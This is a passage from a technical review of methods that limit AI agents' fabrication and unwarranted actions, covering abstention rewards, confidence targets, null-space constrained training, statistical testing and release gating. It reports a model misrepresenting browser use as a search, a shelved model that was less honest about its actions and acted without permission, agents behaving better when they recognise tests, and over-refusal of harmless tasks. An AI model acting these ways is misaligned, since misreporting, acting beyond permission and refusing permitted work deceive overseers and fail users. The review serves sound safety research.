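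Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, studied harmful actions, not fabrication. Their agents can run a safety check before acting and can refuse by calling a special tool. During training, a judge compares complete attempts at the same task and prefers those in which the agent refuses early to those in which it stops after doing something unsafe. With this training, Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour fell from 0.18 to 0.09, and its score on the harmless tasks it attempted rose from 0.51 to 0.61.

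Phi-4 instead became less cautious. Its refusal rate on harmless tasks fell from 43% to 19% after training, but its harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09. The same training had made the other model more cautious, so a developer could not have used it to set a particular rate.

### Changing the reward for abstaining

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong answer earned −1. Each cell gives the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

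| Reward for abstaining | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 15% / 6% / 78% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41% |

Every increase in the reward reduced both correct and wrong answers, so raising it mainly changed the trade-off between them. Some results were probably below the frontier. With the option to abstain, the untrained Qwen model got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong, while the version trained with a reward of 0 got 55.7% right and almost the same share wrong. The test had only about 100 questions, so chance could explain part of this difference.

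Adjusting the reward is also an unreliable way to choose a rate. Granite's abstentions rose from 7% to 78% when the reward increased by 0.25, but Zhang and colleagues found that similar changes had little effect on TruthRL.

Making the reward for abstaining depend on the question works better. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, the basic reward for abstaining is 1 − s^γ, where s is the agent's estimated chance of success on the question and γ sets how strongly training encourages answering. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns about 0.21 on a question with a 30% chance of success and 0.04 on one with an 80% chance. The program then adjusts these rewards if the agent abstains too often or too rarely, as described earlier. *TIAR* (2026) also adapts training to the difficulty of each question.

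For search agents that had first learned from a stronger model's examples, the results were as follows.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Adapted to the question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

The adaptive reward lowered correct answers by 2.3 percentage points and wrong answers by 15.7 compared with no reward for abstaining. It gave 4 points more correct answers than the fixed reward at nearly the same error rate. This advantage was smaller for more cautious agents. With γ = 1, the agent got 45.8% right and 15.9% wrong, only about one point more correct than fixed rewards would give at that error rate.

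### A confidence target in the prompt

The methods above each produce a model with one level of caution. In contrast, He and colleagues let the user state an accuracy target p in the prompt. The training penalty for a wrong answer is p / (1 − p), which is 1 for a target of 50%, 9 for 90% and 99 for 99%.

Such large penalties made training unstable once the researchers removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation. They therefore multiplied all rewards at a given target p by (1 − p)^b. With b = 1 and a 90% target, the reward is 0.1 for a correct answer and −0.9 for a wrong one. The threshold for answering remains 90% because both values shrink by the same factor. They raised b gradually from 0 to 1 during training. When they kept b at 0, the abstention rate fluctuated sharply, and at 1, the target did not affect the model's behavior.

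Learning to follow targets had little effect on accuracy. When the 4-billion-parameter model had to answer every question, it averaged 46.6% accuracy over eight benchmarks, compared with 47.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 52.4% and 52.3%. On competition mathematics, raising a low target removed many wrong answers while the share of correct ones barely changed.

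The researchers also compared the method with RLCR, which trains a model to report its confidence and leaves a separate rule to decide whether to answer. On the two larger models, the methods had similar error rates when they answered the same share of questions. The confidence target therefore did not clearly improve the tradeoff between errors and questions answered, but it gave users finer control. The model responded to targets that differed by one percentage point, while RLCR reported confidence only in steps of ten points.

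Stating an accuracy target in the prompt does not guarantee that the model will meet it. On two of the mathematics benchmarks, the smaller model met every target tested. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts, its accuracy fell short by an average of 38 points, which implies that it was right on only about 8% of the questions it chose to answer. A model cannot follow a target if it cannot predict which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

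### Using these signals inside a constraint

None of these methods measures the fabrication rate during training and adjusts the training to keep it at a set level. Llama trained with TruthRL, for instance, gave false answers to 14.9% of the questions in one benchmark and 24.9% in another, and the developers had chosen neither figure. Several of the methods could still be used as parts of a constrained method, but there appear to be no published tests of these combinations.

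TruthRL would need the smallest change. Its judge already separates correct answers, abstentions and false answers, so a multiplier could replace the fixed penalty of 1. The developer would also have to change GRPO's normalization for the multiplier to take effect.

Subtracting the binary reward from 1 gives a suitable cost, which is 1 for each response with a detected error and 0 for every other response. The average cost is the share of responses with detected errors. The developer would need a separate reward for useful answers. The penalty could then shrink once the rate was within budget, whereas the original reward keeps pushing the rate towards zero. The program finds no contradictions when it retrieves irrelevant documents, so the developer would also have to measure how many errors it misses.

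StateAlign's data labels the right action for each example, which would make two limits easier to measure. One could cap the share of missing-tool examples in which the agent fails to decline, and the other the share of ordinary examples in which it fails to act. StateAlign's comparison between situations could also help when every response in a group contains a fabrication. A multiplier cannot help there, but the comparison still discourages the parts of each response that do not fit the situation.

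A developer could use the confidence target to adjust the fabrication rate without retraining the model. They could measure the rate on recent requests, raise the target when the rate is over budget, and lower it when the rate is under. Stating a target of 60%, for instance, is equivalent to giving the model a multiplier of 1.5, so this method is close to the proposal by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues to make the multiplier an input to the policy. It might work well on mathematics, where the model responds to its target, but on obscure facts the rate could stay over budget even at the highest target.

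## Does a limit kept in training hold on new tasks and after further training?

An expected-rate constraint limits the average fabrication rate on the episodes that the training program samples and checks. An agent can finish training within a 5% limit and still fabricate far more often later, because users make requests unlike those in training or because the developer trains it further without the constraint.

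In *The Reasoning Trap*, for example, training on arithmetic alone raised tool fabrication, which a limit measured on arithmetic would have missed. Yin and colleagues tested saved versions of the model at regular intervals and found that both tool-fabrication rates kept rising as training continued. A developer who ran the same tests could have caught the increase early.

### Unfulfillable requests at every stage

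Developers often train an agent in several stages, for example on arithmetic, then programming, then tool use. To maintain a limit on fabrication, they have to include requests that the agent cannot fulfil at every stage, even those that don't involve tools. They should also carry the multiplier over between stages. If it restarts at zero, the agent has to exceed its fabrication budget again before the penalty grows large enough to enforce the limit.

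A handful of unfulfillable requests per step is too few to measure the fabrication rate reliably. Suppose each step of arithmetic training uses 64 requests, with eight responses to each, and the developer makes 10% of the requests unfulfillable, or about six per step. If the agent always behaves the same way on the same request, the eight responses provide no more information than one. If it also fabricates on 5% of the unfulfillable requests, almost three-quarters of the steps will contain no fabrication. An average over 50 steps would cover about 320 unfulfillable requests and have a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, but the agent may have changed by then. With a larger share of unfulfillable requests, the developer could measure the rate in fewer steps, but fewer requests would be left for arithmetic training.

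### What an average can hide

Even when training includes the right requests, an agent can keep its average fabrication rate within the limit while fabricating often on one kind of request. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Kind of request | Fabrication rate | Share in training | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has everything it needs | 1% | 80% | 70% |
| Information is missing | 2% | 10% | 10% |
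| The tool is missing | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| Overall fabrication rate | | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The agent exactly meets a 5% fabrication limit in training, although it fabricates on 40% of the requests whose tool is missing. When those requests become twice as common, the overall rate rises to 8.9%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

A separate 5% limit on each kind of request would prevent this, because if every kind stays within 5%, any mixture of them does too. The limits would not protect against new kinds of request or harder requests of the same kind.

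Separate limits make it harder to measure whether the agent is complying, because each category has fewer episodes. In a batch of 512 independent episodes, a category with a 10% share has only about 51, so at a true fabrication rate of 5% the standard error is 3 points, compared with 1 point for the whole batch. Separate limits can also reduce utility, because the agent can no longer use its whole fabrication allowance where it gains the most correct answers per fabrication. In the earlier example with 100 requests, a 5% limit on each of the three groups would allow 1.5 fabrications on the 30 uncertain requests. The agent could then attempt 3.75 of them and would answer 49.75 of the 100 requests correctly, compared with 51.25 under a single limit.

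Limiting each type of error separately may be worth the extra effort. In Chen and colleagues' simulated clinic, training with GRPO and a combined reward slightly increased how often the agent chose correctly between treatment and referral, from 47.4% of cases to 48.7%. Missed referrals fell by 6.0 points, but unnecessary referrals rose by 7.4 points. A single limit on wrong decisions would not have prevented that rise, because the overall error rate fell.

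### Protecting existing behaviour from later updates

A developer could also restrict how later training changes the network. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) developed one such method, NSPO, to teach a model to refuse harmful requests without losing its general abilities. NSPO constrains the direction of each update and has no budget or multiplier.

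Much of a language model consists of layers that multiply an input by a matrix of weights, W. The researchers run general tasks through the original model and collect a layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix K. The layer's outputs are then WK. If training changes the weights by Δ, the outputs become

(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK,

so they stay the same whenever ΔK = 0. Updates that satisfy this equation lie in what the researchers call the null space of K.

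Suppose a layer has just two weights, (2, 3), and the only input to protect is (1, 1), which gives an output of 2 + 3 = 5. A training update would add (0.4, 0) to the weights and change the output to 5.4. The projection removes the part of the update that points along (1, 1) and leaves (0.2, −0.2). The weights become (2.2, 2.8), and the output for the protected input is still 5. For a different input, (1, 0), the output changes from 2 to 2.2, so the layer can still learn from that input.

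In a real layer, NSPO calculates the matrix KKᵀ and finds its eigenvectors, which are the directions along which the recorded inputs vary. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly they vary in that direction. NSPO collects the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.0005 in a matrix Û and multiplies every gradient by ÛÛᵀ before updating the weights. The protection is approximate because the eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero.

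Niu and colleagues prove that a small enough projected update never makes the training objective worse. But if everything the model needs to learn lies in protected directions, the projection removes the whole update and the model does not improve.

They trained two models on safety data and protected 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematics and programming tasks. The table shows their average results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct over seven tests of each kind. W-DOOR and BFPO are other safety training methods.

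| Training | Harmful responses | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 58.9 |
| Safe RLHF | 17.7% | 44.3 |
| W-DOOR | 3.8% | 42.5 |
| BFPO | 8.0% | 59.1 |
| NSPO | 3.2% | 59.1 |

NSPO produced the fewest harmful responses and left general ability largely intact. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, it reduced harmful responses from 7.7% to 3.1%, while general ability fell from 43.6 to 43.0. The largest single loss was 2.9 points on a test of instruction following.

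The projection appears to let the model become safer without losing general ability. When the researchers trained with GRPO but without the projection or the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, the model became safe but lost much of its general ability. Restoring the penalty protected its abilities but made the safety training less effective. None of the seven ability tests consists of harmless requests that look harmful, so some of the safety improvement could come from the model refusing requests it should answer.

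To protect honesty instead, a developer would first train an honest agent, record its activations on unfulfillable requests, and then project the updates from capability training to limit changes in those activations. Niu and colleagues did not test this reversal, so how well it would work is a matter of inference. It might work well for arithmetic, because arithmetic training in *The Reasoning Trap* changed the model's activations on tool requests, a kind of drift the projection restricts, and because arithmetic problems have little in common with tool requests.

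Training the agent to use tools would be harder. A request that needs a missing tool can be almost identical to one whose tool is present, so protecting the agent's behaviour on one would block much of what it needs to learn about the other. Niu and colleagues found a similar conflict. When they increased the protected sample from 500 to 2,000 examples, the model kept more of its general ability but became less safe.

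The projection also preserves whatever rate the agent already has, so if the agent fabricates on 35% of no-tool requests when the developer records its activations, perfect protection would keep the rate at 35%. A developer who wants 5% has to lower the rate to 5% before recording the activations, then keep measuring it during later training, because small errors in the protection can add up over thousands of updates.

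### What a program can rule out

A per-action constraint can hold on new tasks and after further training because a program enforces it every time the agent acts. When the agent starts to write a tool's name, the program can set to zero the probability of every token that would not continue the name of an available tool, and rescale the rest to sum to 1. The agent then never calls an invented tool, whatever users ask and however training changes the model. The program needs no detector for this.

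The restriction can turn a call to an invented tool into an unwarranted call to a real one. Suppose a user asks for the time in Park Forest Village, and the only tool changes the time zone of the user's calendar. Suppose also that, without the restriction, the agent calls an invented clock tool in 60% of attempts, calls the time-zone tool in 10% and declines in 30%. If the program intervenes only after the agent has started to write a call, the 60% would become calls to the time-zone tool, and unwarranted actions would rise from 10% to 70%. Adding an option such as "no suitable tool" to the list would let the agent decline at that point, though it might need training to use the option.

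The agent can also still claim in ordinary text that it checked a clock, and it can misreport what it did with a real tool. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes "calculator hacking", in which a model used a listed tool, its browser, as a calculator and presented this as a search.

Chen and colleagues' clinic shows the same limit for decisions. Their program allows only the actions that make sense at each stage, so an agent cannot prescribe treatment before making a diagnosis. If the agent requests a test result that is not in the patient's record, the program returns a message that it is unavailable. Under these rules, the agent trained with constrained GRPO still missed 82.1% of the referrals patients needed, because the rules also allowed it to treat the patient.

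### How many clean episodes are enough?

Where no program can rule out an error, the developer has to test the finished agent. If its true fabrication rate is p, the probability of finding no fabrications in n independent episodes is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the true fabrication rate is 1%, the probability of seeing no fabrications in n independent episodes first falls below 5% at n = 299. About 300 episodes without a fabrication therefore support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. A test that allows a few fabrications needs more episodes to support the same claim.

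| Fabrications found | Episodes needed for a 1% limit | Episodes needed for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 59 |
| 1 | 473 | 93 |
| 2 | 628 | 124 |
| 3 | 773 | 153 |

The developer has to choose a row before testing, because adding episodes after each failure until the agent passes would give a bad agent several chances to pass by luck. The smallest test also often fails good agents. An agent with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would complete 299 episodes without a fabrication only 22% of the time.

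The result applies only to the distribution of tasks the developer sampled. If 30 of 300 clean episodes involved a missing tool, those 30 show only that the fabrication rate on such requests is below about 9.5%. To establish a rate below 1% separately for each of five categories, the developer would need about 1,500 clean episodes in total, or about 2,300 to have 95% confidence in all five claims at once. Three hundred rewordings of one request would not count as 300 independent episodes. If the detector misses 40% of fabrications, 299 episodes without a detected fabrication show only that the true rate is below about 1.7%.

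Further training changes the agent, so the earlier fabrication test result is out of date. The developer has to repeat the test after each stage of training, preferably with new requests.

### Making the test part of training

High-confidence methods, also called Seldonian methods, train and test a model in one procedure. For example, the method by Chittepu and colleagues described earlier returns a trained model only if held-out data show, with a chosen confidence such as 95%, that the model is within the limit.

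To have a good chance of passing, the candidate needs a true fabrication rate well below the limit. With the 1,000 test episodes and 5% limit of the earlier example, it needs a rate of about 3.2% to pass nine times out of ten. In the example with 100 requests, lowering the budget from 5% to 3.2% would reduce correct answers from 51.25 to about 48.6. With 10,000 test episodes, a rate of about 4.4% would be enough, and the loss would be only about one correct answer.

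The guarantee is that the procedure has at most a 5% chance of returning a model that breaks the limit, but more than 5% of the models it returns may still break it. Suppose a developer tests 100 candidates against a 1% limit with 299 episodes each, and 90 have rates just over 1% while ten have rates of 0.5%. Four or five of the 90 would pass by luck, and about two of the ten would pass, so most of the models that passed would break the limit. A developer who keeps retraining until a model passes runs the same risk.

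### Test tasks and real use

A test is more informative when its tasks resemble what users will ask. OpenAI has tried to make its tests more realistic by replaying recent conversations. It removes the old model's last response, has a new model write a replacement, and counts how often the replacements contain each kind of misbehaviour. It can then compare these rates with the rates it finds after release.

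OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million conversations in this way and registered predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before it released GPT-5.4 Thinking. The median error across this and earlier models was a factor of 1.5. If such a method predicted a fabrication rate of 4%, an error of that size would mean the true rate was 2.7% or 6%. To stay within a 5% limit despite such an error, a developer would need a prediction of about 3.3% or lower, and half of OpenAI's errors were larger. The method cannot reliably measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

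Some of the error came from users, who make different requests once they have a more capable model. OpenAI found that using the most recent conversations may reduce this part. A larger share came from imperfect simulation. This matters especially for agents, because replaying their tool calls on a live system could cause harm. For coding agents, a second language model imitated the tools, with access to the original files and records of past calls. The resulting episodes were so realistic that a model trying to tell them from real ones did little better than chance.

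Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's conversations. Predictions based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In a companion study, OpenAI found that predictions from the public data were worst where real use had moved furthest from it, especially for technical and agentic misbehaviour, which probably includes tool fabrication.

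Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to behave well only when it recognizes a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of the tasks in traditional evaluations such as SWE-Bench. An agent that is more honest when it recognizes a test could stay within a fabrication limit during testing but exceed it with users.

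### A limit applied at release

A developer can also leave training unconstrained and refuse to release a model that does badly in tests. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the model had fallen short on safety.

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal*) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had regressed in two areas. It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. These regressions correspond closely to fabrication and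 unwarranted action. No public account of the decision mentions OpenAI using constrained optimization to train the model.

Jain's comparison suggests that OpenAI judged the model at least partly against its predecessor. A developer can do this without setting an absolute limit on the fabrication rate, but small increases are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5%, the developer would need to test each model on about 6,000 independent episodes.

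A release threshold applies however the developer trained the model, and it can catch problems that the training constraint did not measure. It doesn't improve the model, though, and by the time a model fails, the developer has already paid for the training. Earlier checks would reduce this waste. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, including alignment tests at the internal stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. If that documentation included fabrication rates for each category of request, a developer could catch an increase in time to change the training.
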